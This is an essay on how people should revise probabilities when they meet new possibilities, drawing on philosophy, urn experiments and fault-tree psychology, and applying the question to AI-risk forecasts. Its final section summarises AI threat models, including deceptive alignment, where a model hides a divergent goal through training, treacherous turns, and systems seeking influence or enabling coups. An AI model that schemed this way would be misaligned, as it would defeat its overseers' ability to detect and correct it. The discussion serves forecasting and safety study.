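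Bradley calls Mahtani's objection "completely sound" but rejects this solution. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to accept an even bet on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with q. It doesn't follow that she is 50% confident that quetzals can fly, or that she should be once she hears of them.

Bradley instead takes up an idea from a 2020 draft by the philosopher Joe Roussos, that of deciding how the old possibilities correspond to the new ones before applying the rule. If the old "tails" corresponds to lion and Stonehenge together, then heads must remain as probable as the two combined. If the old "Bob or a tenant" corresponds to Bob alone, then the landlord must remain as probable as Bob. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos separates "awareness revision", the stage at which the possibilities change, from "belief extension",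 the stage at which a rule like reverse Bayesianism would apply.

This removes the contradiction, but the rule now depends on a judgement it does not supply. Bradley acknowledges that the account still needs to explain why one correspondence is better than another. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* avoids the choice between expansion and refinement by treating all awareness growth as refinement, with catch-alls for whatever a person cannot yet describe. But the person watching the coin would still have to decide which of her old possibilities Stonehenge belonged to.

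### Restricting the rule

In an early draft, Steele and Stefánsson proposed repairing the rule by applying it only to pairs of old possibilities that the discovery has no bearing on. They counted a discovery as irrelevant to the comparison between A and B if it excluded both, or if the ratio of A to B given the new possibility was the same as the old ratio. Mahtani's coin is a counterexample. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule would still require the two to stay equally probable.

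In their book, Steele and Stefánsson add a further condition, which they call Awareness Rigidity. A and B must each keep their old probability on the assumption that the truth lies among the old possibilities. The coin example fails this condition. If we set Stonehenge aside, the lion has 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 37.5%, down from 50%.

When a new possibility excludes both A and B and the further condition holds, the probabilities of A and B must shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that because this conclusion follows logically from the conditions, the restricted rule only describes when we can expect ratios to stay the same and does not prescribe what to believe.

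They doubt that any general norm of this kind exists, because a discovery can change how all the old possibilities relate to one another, with no clear limit on which credences it affects. The philosopher Pettigrew has looked for a norm in the standard arguments for Bayesian updating. Those arguments all support the same norms for responding to evidence, but several different norms for awareness growth.

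### When the discovery discredits the old probabilities

A discovery might also give someone a reason to distrust her old ratios without being evidence about the old possibilities. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) asks why a person should keep ratios that she based on a picture of the world that turned out to be incomplete.

Schipper models this with second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about which set of probabilities is right. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that rain and no rain are equally probable, and 10% confident that rain is twice as probable as no rain. She reports the ratio from the view she is most confident in, which is 1:1. She then becomes aware that there could be a strong wind. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how probable wind is, so her 1:1 view could split into ten versions with different probabilities for wind, each with 9%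 of her confidence. If her 2:1 view has only one version, it keeps its 10% and becomes the view she is most confident in. She then reports 2:1, although she followed reverse Bayesianism for both her first-order and second-order beliefs.

With enough versions, this can happen however small her initial doubt was. But it depends on her choosing a single view. If she instead averaged her views, weighted by her confidence in each, she would give rain a 51.7% chance both before and after the discovery. Her total confidence in 1:1 also stays at 90%, so the model works better as an explanation of how someone can appear to break the rule than as evidence that she had a good reason to.

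Discovering a new possibility gives a forecaster good reason to change the ratio between old ones only if it lowers her confidence in the method behind that ratio. Suppose she thinks one kind of accident is twice as probable as another because she could list twice as many ways for it to happen. If she then learns that she overlooked an important kind of accident, she may reasonably decide that counting the ways she can think of is a poor method. Another method could give a different ratio, even though the newly discovered accident has nothing to do with the other two.

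Schipper thinks the rule is more plausible for discoveries that leave a person's outlook intact than for "transformative" ones, but still expects it to have a productive future. This is mostly because economists who study contracts and disclosure often need to compare probability ratios before and after someone becomes aware of something, and their results are much easier to derive if the ratios stay fixed.

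### Later estimates also contain ordinary learning

As the patient with three possible diseases illustrated, someone can follow the rule and still report different credences later because of ordinary learning. Piermont also works out which changes in ratios such learning can explain. After the doctor's call, A was still twice as probable as B, but it had gone from twice to four times as probable as C because the test had ruled out one variant of C. In general, the ratio between two old possibilities stays the same if the evidence rules out no part of either. If the evidence rules out part of only one, that one can only become less probable relative to the other.

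This condition is testable. The patient would have violated it if he had raised the probability of C relative to A. It also holds over any number of discoveries and pieces of evidence, so a researcher would not need to record every intermediate belief.

But the condition barely constrains a person who learns something along a dimension she had never considered. Suppose a forecaster has never asked herself whether companies will let anyone download their most capable AI models. She becomes aware of the question and then learns that they will. Each of her old scenarios now divides into a part where the models are available and a part where they are not, and she has ruled out the second part of each. Piermont's condition then requires only that anything she considered impossible stays impossible. The ratios between her other scenarios can rise or fall by any amount.

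This is a serious problem for any test on historical data. Suppose that in 2020 the forecaster from the earlier example gave 4% to AI systems seizing control and 2% to terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. In 2021 she heard of a new scenario, gave it 3% and followed the rule exactly, which left the old scenarios at 3.88% and 1.94%. In 2023 she saw evidence that was twice as probable if the pathogen scenario was going to happen as if it was not. Conditionalising on it put both old scenarios at 3.8%. Someone who had only her estimates from 2020 and 2023 would see the ratio fall from 2:1 to 1:1 and might attribute the change to the new scenario. Later evidence could also hide a real violation by returning the ratio to its original value.

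Old estimates can therefore test the rule only if we know what else the forecaster learned between them, or if she made them so close together that she had little time to learn anything else.

### Gradual loss of control and sudden takeover

A new AI scenario is especially likely to bear on an old one because AI scenarios usually come with arguments. Suppose a woman gives 6% to a sudden takeover by an AI system, 2% to an AI-assisted pandemic and 92% to no catastrophe. She then hears an argument that people may lose control gradually, by handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. One premise is that many companies will have AI systems of similar ability, which improve in small steps. If so, a single system is less likely to get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, so the argument for gradual loss of control is also an argument against sudden takeover. The argument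 has no obvious bearing on the pandemic.

Here is what she might report if she gives the gradual scenario 5%:

| How she understands the argument | No catastrophe | Sudden takeover | Pandemic | Gradual loss | Total AI risk | Takeover : pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing it | 92% | 6% | 2% | – | 8% | 3 : 1 |
| No bearing on the old possibilities | 87.4% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 5% | 12.6% | 3 : 1 |
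| Makes takeover half as probable relative to the other old possibilities | 90.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 5% | 9.9% | 1.5 : 1 |
| Makes takeover 1.5 times as probable relative to them | 84.9% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 5% | 15.1% | 4.5 : 1 |
| Gradual loss was part of what she meant by "takeover" | 92% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 1 : 2 |

The argument could raise her probability of takeover if she focuses on a different part of it. A society that has handed most of its decisions to AI systems might be easier for one of them to seize. In the last row, she had given 6% to AI systems ending up in control by any route, but had only pictured it happening suddenly. This case is like Mahtani's coin, with the gradual route in place of Stonehenge.

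If her ratio of takeover to pandemic fell from 3:1 to 1.5:1, that would be evidence against the claim that people always keep their old ratios when they hear of a new scenario. It would not refute Bradley's version of the rule, because Bradley could attribute the change to an inference she made after becoming aware of the scenario. But this defence also makes the rule very hard to test with arguments that a person can absorb in a few minutes.

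The change would not show that she was irrational either, since she could cite the premise about companies with similar systems as her reason for lowering her estimate of takeover. It would be stranger for her to accept that premise, agree that it counted against takeover and still leave the ratio at 3:1.

She would find it harder to justify a changed ratio if she had heard only a bare description of gradual loss of control, had never meant that by "takeover", and saw no connection between the new scenario and either of the old ones. She might still say that the discovery had made her distrust how she arrived at her old numbers, but she would then need to explain why a better method would raise the probability of the pandemic relative to that of takeover.

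## What do experiments show about how people make room for new possibilities?

Economists have used urns to test whether people follow reverse Bayesianism, because they can introduce a new possibility that has no bearing on the old ones and ask people for their credences just before and just after. *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants on average kept the ratios between their credences in the old possibilities about the same. An older line of research in psychology seems less favourable to the rule. When a list of causes was incomplete, people put far too little of the missing probability into "other".

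### Adding a new prize to an urn

Experiment 1 had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe, who watched draws from an urn that held 24 balls marked 80 and 36 balls marked 190. The numbers were prizes in tokens, and each token was worth five cents. Nobody told the participants how many balls of each kind there were. One participant drew a ball and put it back 20 times. The others then estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to a draw.

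The experimenters then drew a ball from a second urn to reveal a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. They emptied all 15 of the second urn's balls into the original urn without saying how many there were, and asked participants to estimate all three probabilities. The true probabilities had gone from 40% and 60% to 32%, 48% and 20%. All the old balls were still in the urn, so participants had no reason to change their estimate of the ratio between the two original probabilities.

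Participants had money at stake. If the computer picked one of a participant's probability estimates for payment, it compared that estimate with a random number. If the estimate was higher, her chance of winning the prize was the true probability in the urn. Otherwise, her chance was equal to the random number. Exaggerating could only hurt her chances, by leaving her with the urn when the random number offered better odds.

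Ideally, the surprise would have been unannounced and would also have affected what people earned from their earlier answers, but the experimenters worried that this would amount to deception. They therefore told some participants that the urn held "two and only two prizes" and based the payment for their first selling price on a draw made before the new balls went in. They warned the others that new balls might be added at any point, and based that payment on a draw made afterwards. With two possible new prizes, this made four treatments:

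| Warned? | New prize | Size of average change in ratio | Bayes factor | Moved one way | Moved the other way | Same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 15 | 0.007 | 14.8 | 23 | 29 | 23 |
| No | 375 | 0.039 | 6.6 | 32 | 31 | 12 |
| Yes | 15 | 0.016 | 9.7 | 37 | 33 | 23 |
| Yes | 375 | 0.007 | 16.4 | 61 | 29 | 10 |

The ratio is the probability of the 80-token prize divided by that of the 190-token prize. The true ratio was two-thirds throughout, and the average changes are small compared with that. The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit an average change of zero than a non-zero one. By the usual rule of thumb, a Bayes factor above 3 is strong evidence for an average change of zero.

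The last treatment has the highest Bayes factor, but it is also the only one in which a rank test rejected the rule (p = 0.011, or 0.043 after correcting for four tests). These results are compatible because the Bayes factor depends on the average change, while a rank test also reflects how many people moved in each direction. Twice as many participants moved one way as the other, but mostly by small amounts, so the average stayed near zero.

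### Averages and individuals

Of the 343 participants whose ratios could be compared, 275 (80%) changed theirs. The averages stayed near zero because most changes were small and they went in both directions.

Many of the changes were probably due to rounding. Someone who started with the correct 40% and 60% should have ended with 32% and 48%, but she might have preferred round numbers and written 30% and 50%. That would count as a change, because her ratio would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.60. Becker and colleagues report that most changes were close to zero, even among people who revised all their estimates. They also found no significant relationship between changes in the ratio and scores on a reasoning test, so confusion is unlikely to be the main cause.

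However, they overstate how uniform the participants were. They infer from their 95% confidence intervals that 95% of participants deviated very little from zero, but a confidence interval for an average shows how uncertain the average is, not the range that contains most people. The widths of the intervals imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of a little over 0.2 in three treatments and about 0.4 in the fourth. That is a lot of variation for a ratio of 0.67, although a few extreme answers account for some of it.

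The participant who wrote 30% and 50% could also have reached those estimates by subtracting 10 percentage points from the probability of each old prize, which is easier than reducing both by the same proportion. If everyone had done this, the average ratio would have changed by about 0.07. The confidence intervals exclude a change of that size in at least three of the four treatments, but only narrowly. The average estimates give the rule more support, because in every treatment the estimate for the more common prize fell further, typically by about 13 points compared with 10 for the rarer one.

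Experiment 1 is therefore good evidence that people had no strong shared tendency to favour one old prize over the other, but much weaker evidence that a given person keeps her ratios when she discovers something new.

### Leaving nothing for the unseen

The two initial estimates did not have to add up to 100%, so any shortfall was the probability a participant left for prizes she had not seen. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants left none.

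This made sense for those who had heard there were only two prizes. But 182 of the 193 participants who knew that new balls might be added also left nothing, even though nobody had told them how many prizes the urn already held. Twenty draws cannot rule out a third prize. If one ball in 20 had carried another prize, the draws would have missed it 36% of the time.

Even after the surprise, only 44 of the 344 participants left room for further possibilities. The increase was statistically significant only among people who had received the warning and then seen the low prize.

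The selling prices suggest that some participants were less certain than their probabilities implied. Before the surprise, participants who had been warned asked for about 135 to 138 tokens for a draw, while unwarned participants asked for 110. Becker and colleagues interpret the higher prices as hope that new prizes would be good, but note that people tend to ask for more when selling something uncertain, whatever they expect of it. Still, people who leave no probability for "other" when nobody has asked about it may not have ruled it out.

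### Discovering colours one at a time

In Experiment 2, 174 participants at the University of Warwick drew marbles from four virtual urns, taking 30 draws from each and returning the marble every time. They knew that each urn held 100 marbles but not which colours. The last urn, for example, had 48 marbles of one colour, 28 of another and 12 each of two more. After every draw, participants estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen, and how many there were of colours they had not yet seen, which gave a direct estimate of "other".

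Becker and colleagues compared participants' ratios immediately before and after a third or fourth colour appeared. None of their nine tests showed a significant change after correction for multiple testing, but two did without it (p = 0.008 and p = 0.033). The correction is normally used to reduce false positives. Because the theory being tested predicted no change, the correction also made the theory harder to refute.

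The averages in this experiment are also less precise. Ratios become unstable when one of the numbers is close to zero. If a participant first answers 40 and 2 marbles, then 40 and 1, her ratio doubles from 20 to 40. One of the nine confidence intervals ran from a fall of 1.27 to a rise of 0.04, and two of the Bayes factors were below 3.

In all nine comparisons, more people lowered the ratio of the likelier colour's probability to the less likely one's than raised it. With the three-colour urn, 59 lowered it, 35 raised it and 75 kept it the same. This could reflect a weak tendency to see the old colours as closer to equally likely after a discovery, but it could also be an artefact of how the "likelier" colour was defined, as whichever one the participant had rated higher just before the discovery. If her answers varied randomly from draw to draw, the higher rating would more often have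 been too high, and her next answers would have tended to bring the two closer together.

Many more people kept their ratios exactly constant than in Experiment 1. This happened in 498 of 1,169 cases across the nine comparisons. But in 320 of those cases the participant had not changed her estimates of the old colours at all, perhaps because a button on the screen let her fill in her previous answer. If her numbers still added up to 100, she must have taken the new colour's marbles entirely from "other", which is pattern (c) from the earlier tables.

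### What happened to "other"

In Karni and Vierø's model, the residual can grow or shrink after a discovery, but in Experiment 2 it usually shrank. In a regression, the number of marbles assigned to unseen colours fell by about 0.7 with each draw and by another 8.4 with each new colour. About a third of participants still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws.

Discovering many colours in one urn did not make people expect more in the next. Participants whose first urn held four colours gave "other" about as much weight in later urns as those whose first urn held two. This might have been sensible, since nobody had said the urns were related.

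The residual did not shrink by as much as the new colour gained. When someone sees green for the first time, green has come out of "colours not yet seen". Unless she has learned something about that whole category, her new estimate for green plus her new estimate for unseen colours should equal her old estimate for unseen colours. Becker and colleagues found that the sum was larger every time:

| New colour discovered | New colour plus new "other", as a multiple of old "other" |
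|---|---|
| Second | 1.23 to 1.48 |
| Third | 1.46 to 2.02 |
| Fourth | 2.23 to 2.32 |

They attribute this mostly to the unpacking effect, the tendency to judge an event more probable when its parts are named. They reason that learning should matter less as the draws accumulate, whereas the excess grew.

That does not settle it, because drawing an unseen colour is itself evidence that unseen colours are common. Suppose a participant thinks 20% of the marbles have unseen colours, about as firmly as if she had drawn ten marbles and two had been new colours. If she then draws another new colour, three out of 11 have been new, and her estimate should rise to 27%, or 1.36 times what it was. Suppose she later thinks 5% have unseen colours, as if one marble in 20 had been new. Another new colour makes it two in 21, or 9.5%, which is 1.9 times her previous estimate. So a careful Bayesian could also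 produce multiples that increase as the residual gets smaller. Some of the excess in Experiment 2 may be due to unpacking, but the experiment cannot show how much.

### When the old evidence may be out of date

A constant ratio is hard to interpret because a participant who hasn't thought any further about the old possibilities will also keep it constant. When registering a follow-up, Becker (2023) acknowledged in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* that the behaviour the rule predicts is "indistinguishable from a null result".

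The follow-up gave people a reason to abandon their old ratios. The 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the mix of colours might change after a certain draw. About half also knew that any new mix would have five equally common colours. Anyone in this group who became convinced that the mix had changed should have reset the ratio between every pair of colours to 1:1, however uneven the earlier draws had been.

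*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the urn research, probably draws on this experiment. It repeats the finding that people do not systematically depart from the rule when the new situation contains parts of the old one. It adds that when the whole situation may have changed, people "eventually overhaul" their picture of it. This counts against the suspicion that participants keep their ratios merely out of inertia, although "eventually" suggests that some inertia remains. The finding also fits Bradley's principle that people should keep their old credences until they have a reason to change them.

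### Fault trees and the missing branches

Decades earlier, psychologists had asked how well people allow for causes that a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers used them to estimate the risks of nuclear reactors, for which there was little direct experience of accidents. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, used a more familiar failure, a car that will not start.

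The same researchers describe the task in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students saw a tree of possible reasons a car would not start, imagined 100 trips delayed by this problem, and estimated how many belonged under each branch. One group's tree had six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Another group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

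Students with the full tree gave "other" 7.8% and the three branches that the second group would not see a total of 39%. The second group's "other" covered all of these, so it should have received 46.8%. In fact it only doubled:

| | Full tree | Shorter tree, if "other" had absorbed the missing branches | Shorter tree, approximate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three branches that both groups saw | 53.2% | 53.2% | 84% |
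| Three missing branches | 39% | – | – |
| Other | 7.8% | 46.8% | 16% |

Only about a fifth of the missing probability went into "other", and the rest went to the branches still shown. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and other engine branches, and also allowed too little for what was missing.

Slovic and colleagues also gave the task to professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average and were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics must all have known that ignition systems fail, but they did not take this into account when filling in "other", so they would count as unaware of it under Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition.

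In another study, the same team asked people how probable it was that the car would fail to start at all. People who saw a shorter tree gave a lower probability. So the tree affected the estimated total as well as how people divided it among causes. Some survey questions about AI have produced the same effect. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. But adding detail to the tree without changing which causes it covered had only small effects.

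### Why people underfill "other"

The usual explanation is availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and a named branch brings examples to mind while "all other problems" does not. Slovic and colleagues thought that discussing an improbable hazard could make it seem riskier for the same reason, regardless of the evidence. They cite the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, when scientists who had raised remote dangers came to regret it as frightening scenarios attracted publicity. This anecdote does not show how much anyone's probability estimate changed.

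Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared availability with two other explanations. One is ambiguity about what each branch covers. If the tree has no ignition branch, a student might count a faulty ignition under "battery". The other is credibility. A student who trusts whoever drew the tree to have named the main causes would conclude that "other" must be small.

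Whether people are making a mistake depends on the explanation. Someone who forgets about ignition faults has made a mistake, but someone who trusts whoever wrote the list has drawn a reasonable inference from it, even if a psychologist had deliberately removed half the list.

### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in 1994, which they called support theory. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

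P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually give a broad category a lower probability than the total they give its parts when they judge each part separately. In one study, participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average estimate was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The average estimate for unnatural causes was 32%, while the averages for specific kinds of unnatural cause added up to 53%.

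They also described a study in which doctors judged the probabilities of different diagnoses for a patient with abdominal pain. Some doctors saw a short list of diagnoses with "none of the above", and others saw a longer list that named more of the alternatives. Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Doctors who saw the longer list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, counting both the newly named diagnoses and those still unnamed.

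Support theory may seem to be a rival to reverse Bayesianism, but it can predict that the ratios between named possibilities stay the same. Suppose A has a support of 40, B has 20 and "other" has 10, and a respondent divides each by the total so that her answers add up to 100%. She then thinks of N, which has a support of 15, and the support for "other" falls only to 8:

| | A | B | N | Other | A : B |
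|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before N | 57.1% | 28.6% | – | 14.3% | 2 : 1 |
| After N | 48.2% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% | 2 : 1 |

A is still twice as probable as B because the support for each is unchanged. But N and "other" now have a combined probability of 27.7%, almost twice the 14.3% that "other" had before. Becker and colleagues also found a stable ratio alongside an unpacking effect in Experiment 2. They treat the unpacking effect as a sign that people can follow reverse Bayesianism without being good Bayesians in general. In support theory, a single process can produce both results.

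The effect of naming the parts depends on how researchers ask the question. When people judge each part separately and researchers add up the answers, the total reliably rises. Sonnemann and colleagues (2013) found this effect even in the prices of markets where people bet on events. Mentioning examples within a single question raises the estimate less reliably. Sloman and colleagues (2004) reported that typical examples made little difference and that atypical ones could lower the estimate, apparently because they drew attention away from the more likely ways for the event to happen. Mentioning one exotic way for AI to cause a catastrophe might therefore lower someone's estimate of the total risk, while asking about that scenario separately would probably raise the sum.

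### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen proposed a simpler mechanism in 2005. They argued that people who have to divide 100% among several categories start by giving each the same share, and then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. Their answers therefore depend on the number of categories, an effect Fox and Clemen called partition dependence. They found it in five studies, including one with experts in decision analysis. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject.

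One simple way to model this is to make each answer 30% equal shares and 70% real belief. Suppose someone believes that A has a probability of 60%, B has 10% and everything else has 30%. She then splits the 30% into 10% for N and 20% for "other":

| | A | B | N | Other | A : B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 6 : 1 |
| Answers with three categories | 52% | 17% | – | 31% | 3.1 : 1 |
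| Answers with four categories | 49.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 21.5% | 3.4 : 1 |

With three categories, each answer includes 10 points that reflect only the length of the list, and with four it includes 7.5. Her beliefs about A and B have not changed, but both answers fall by 2.5 points, and the ratio between them rises a little. In other versions of the model, the ratio does not change.

In both versions, a category receives some probability just for being on the list. Fox and Clemen argued that this could explain much of the fault-tree result. Removing three branches raises each remaining category's equal share from a seventh to a quarter, whether or not the respondent has forgotten about ignition faults.

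### How both findings can be right

The urn experiments mainly compared one named possibility with another, while the fault-tree study compared named possibilities with "other". A person can keep 80 tokens and 190 tokens in the same ratio and still underestimate the probability of everything she has not named.

The fault-tree answers resemble reverse Bayesianism applied to the wrong categories. If the students with the shorter tree had ignored the missing branches and scaled up everything else, they would have given the named branches 87% and "other" 13%, close to their actual answers of 84% and 16%. Going from the shorter tree to the full one, the named branches lose about a third of their probability and "other" loses half, so the added branches take probability from both. This is close to pattern (a), but the correct answer was pattern (c), because "other" already covered every branch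 that the full tree added. The comparison is only suggestive, since different students saw the two trees and nobody experienced a discovery.

The tasks also differed in how much information they gave participants. In Experiment 1, participants saw that the new balls came from a separate urn and that the old ones stayed where they were, so the new prize was clearly outside the old possibilities and did not affect how common they were relative to each other. The reasons a car may fail to start are not so clearly separated. A dead battery may itself result from a fault elsewhere, and the student had to decide for herself what each branch covered and what the list had missed.

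Judging AI risk is more like judging the fault tree, because nobody can inspect the set of possible catastrophes or watch someone add one to it. Scenarios overlap, and the people who describe them choose what to include. Becker and colleagues suggest testing the rule on more complex events, where it is less obvious how a surprise fits with existing beliefs. Forecasters also have far less experience of AI catastrophes than mechanics have of cars. If partition dependence weakens with knowledge, as Fox and Clemen found, it should be stronger in forecasters' judgments about AI than in mechanics' judgments about cars.

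But the fault-tree study did not follow anyone over time, so its respondents had no earlier answers to stay consistent with. An AI researcher who hears of a new scenario may remember her earlier estimate and want to stay consistent with it, as the participants who pressed the button in Experiment 2 perhaps did. The fault-tree result is therefore a better guide to how estimates differ between people who saw different lists than to how one person's estimates change.

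As a rough illustration, suppose the forecaster who began with 90% for no catastrophe, 4% for A, 2% for B and 4% for "other" had always meant "other" to cover scenario N. Naming N and giving it 3% should then leave her total AI risk at 10%. But if only a fifth of N's probability came out of "other", as in the car study, and the rest came proportionally from everything else, she would report 87.75% for no catastrophe, 3.9% for A, 1.95% for B, 3% for N and 3.4% for "other". Her total AI risk would rise to 12.25%, close to the 12.7% she would reach under reverse Bayesianism if she had never allowed for N.

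## Were the AI threat models new possibilities?

Reverse Bayesianism makes a prediction only when someone recognises a possibility she had not considered. Between 2019 and 2025, AI safety researchers described deceptive alignment, the two scenarios in Christiano's "What failure looks like", Critch's multi-agent failures, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. None of these was wholly new to the field, but they may have been new to the many people who first heard of them from these publications.

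Finding a precursor does not settle whether a threat model was a new possibility, because almost everything has a precursor. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces the idea that machines could endanger humanity back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. If "machines end up in control" counts as a single possibility, hardly any scenario since then has expanded awareness. It is more useful to ask where someone who knew only the precursor would have placed the new scenario on her list of risks. If it fell under a risk already on the list, she refined that risk. If she already had the same scenario in mind without a name for it, her awareness did not grow. Her awareness expanded only if nothing on her list covered the scenario.

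### Deceptive alignment

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that this could produce a model that pursues a different goal. If the model also understands that a low score will lead to further adjustment, it has a reason to behave as its developers want until training ends. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

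In their example, a model moves around a grid for five rounds, and training can adjust it only after each of the first two. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the model's goal is to reach corner B. If it goes to B in the first round, the adjustment changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

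*Risks from Learned Optimization*, which described deceptive alignment, came out in June 2019. The clearest precursor to that idea is the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that, in the most extreme case, deceptive alignment could lead to such a turn.

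Deceptive alignment was therefore a refinement. Someone who had already listed "a misaligned AI system takes over" as a possibility could split it into takeovers by systems that had deceived their developers in training and takeovers by other systems. The new part was the account of how training could produce the deception. On that account, the model must have a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment to its parameters, have some idea of what training rewards, and expect the adjustments to stop eventually.

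That account could still have given someone a reason to raise her estimate of the probability of takeover. If a deceptive model would also behave well in tests, good test results are weaker evidence of safety than she had thought, just as the surprise party made the visit weaker evidence of an affair.

### What failure looks like

Three months earlier, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had described two ways AI could go wrong. In "going out with a whimper", AI makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, and society gradually loses the ability to steer towards what people really want. In "going out with a bang", training produces systems that seek influence and make themselves useful to get it. Once people depend on these systems too heavily to recover from many failures at once, a war or natural disaster sets off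 a cascade in which the systems stop cooperating.

Christiano wrote that "None of the concerns in this post are novel". His "going out with a bang" scenario was an instance of "optimization daemons", an older term for the unintended goal-seeking systems that Hubinger and colleagues later analysed. Hubinger and colleagues treat the scenario as an example of deceptive alignment, so anyone who listed the two as separate risks would have counted some possible futures twice.

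Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks includes a precursor to the whimper, in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's potential or core values. Christiano added a mechanism based on machine learning. Of the two scenarios, the whimper comes closer to an expansion. A reader who had only pictured a malicious system seizing power would have had no category for a catastrophe in which people get richer for a while and may never agree that anything has gone wrong. She may even have counted such futures as "no catastrophe".

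### Multi-agent failures

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, told stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system being the cause. In the main story, competition pushes companies to automate management, engineering and eventually everything else. The companies come to trade mostly with each other in a "production web" that doesn't need people, and they use up the farmland and drinking water that people depend on. In another story, an automated system for detecting attacks malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone.

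Critch published these stories in March 2021 and listed several precursors. The closest to the production web is the "ascended economy", a term the blogger Scott Alexander coined in 2016 for a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and comes to disregard their values. Critch gave this known idea a new name and much more detail.

Critch's more original claim was that the outcome hardly depends on who does what. He told the story with managers automated first, then with engineers first, and then with banks that automate themselves to keep up with the automated companies. Each version ended the same way because the competitive pressure was the same. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process.

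This is a way of explaining catastrophes, so it should not be listed as a separate catastrophe. Critch compared the agent-focused and process-focused views to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body. He also noted that an accidental war could result from such a process. Like the tenant's thought about interest rates, the idea cuts across possibilities that were already on the list.

### Gradual disempowerment

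Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens has more reason to keep them productive than one funded by oil revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that as AI takes over the work, this dependence will weaken in the economy, culture and government. People could then lose their influence permanently, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

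*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) named many precursors, including Bostrom's whimper, the ascended economy and Christiano's post. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that one of Critch and Russell's 2023 categories "matches ours", and the passage they quoted describes the production web. Kasirzadeh had proposed a similar "accumulative" risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In that account, AI slowly weakens economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment does not require a trigger.

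In October 2024, Critch put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, so he can't have first become aware of the possibility three months later.

Even so, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as part of a recent "new class" of scenarios. The name was new, and Kulveit and colleagues also combined arguments that earlier authors had mostly made about one part of society at a time. They argued that attempts to fix one part could make another worse. For example, a government that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI gains economic power over them. But the possibility itself was familiar to anyone who had followed the earlier work.

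### AI-enabled coups

A small group trying to seize a country has usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues argued that AI systems could replace these people, so that a head of state or the leaders of an AI company could stage a coup with very few accomplices. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or someone might have secretly trained them to be.

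Kulveit and colleagues had made much the same point about refusal in January. They wrote that security forces can disobey orders or let a government fall, and that automating them would weaken both checks. They cited 2018 work on AI surveillance and autonomous military units, which is probably the clearest precursor.

Researchers had also worried for years about people misusing AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as one of the two scenarios that dominated discussion of AI risk. If a forecaster's "misuse" category covered any harm people deliberately cause with AI, coups refined it, but if it covered only harm by terrorists and criminals, a coup by a president was an expansion.

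### New to whom?

The same scenario could be familiar to one researcher and new to another:

| Threat model | Named | Clearest precursor | For someone who knew the precursor | More likely to be new to someone who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | June 2019 | Treacherous turn (2014) | Refinement of AI takeover | Took good behaviour in tests as proof of safety |
| What failure looks like | March 2019 | Bostrom's whimper (2002) and optimization daemons | Known ideas in more detail | Pictured only a sudden takeover |
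| Multi-agent failures | March 2021 | Ascended economy (2016) | Known idea with a new name | Expected one AI system or person to be responsible |
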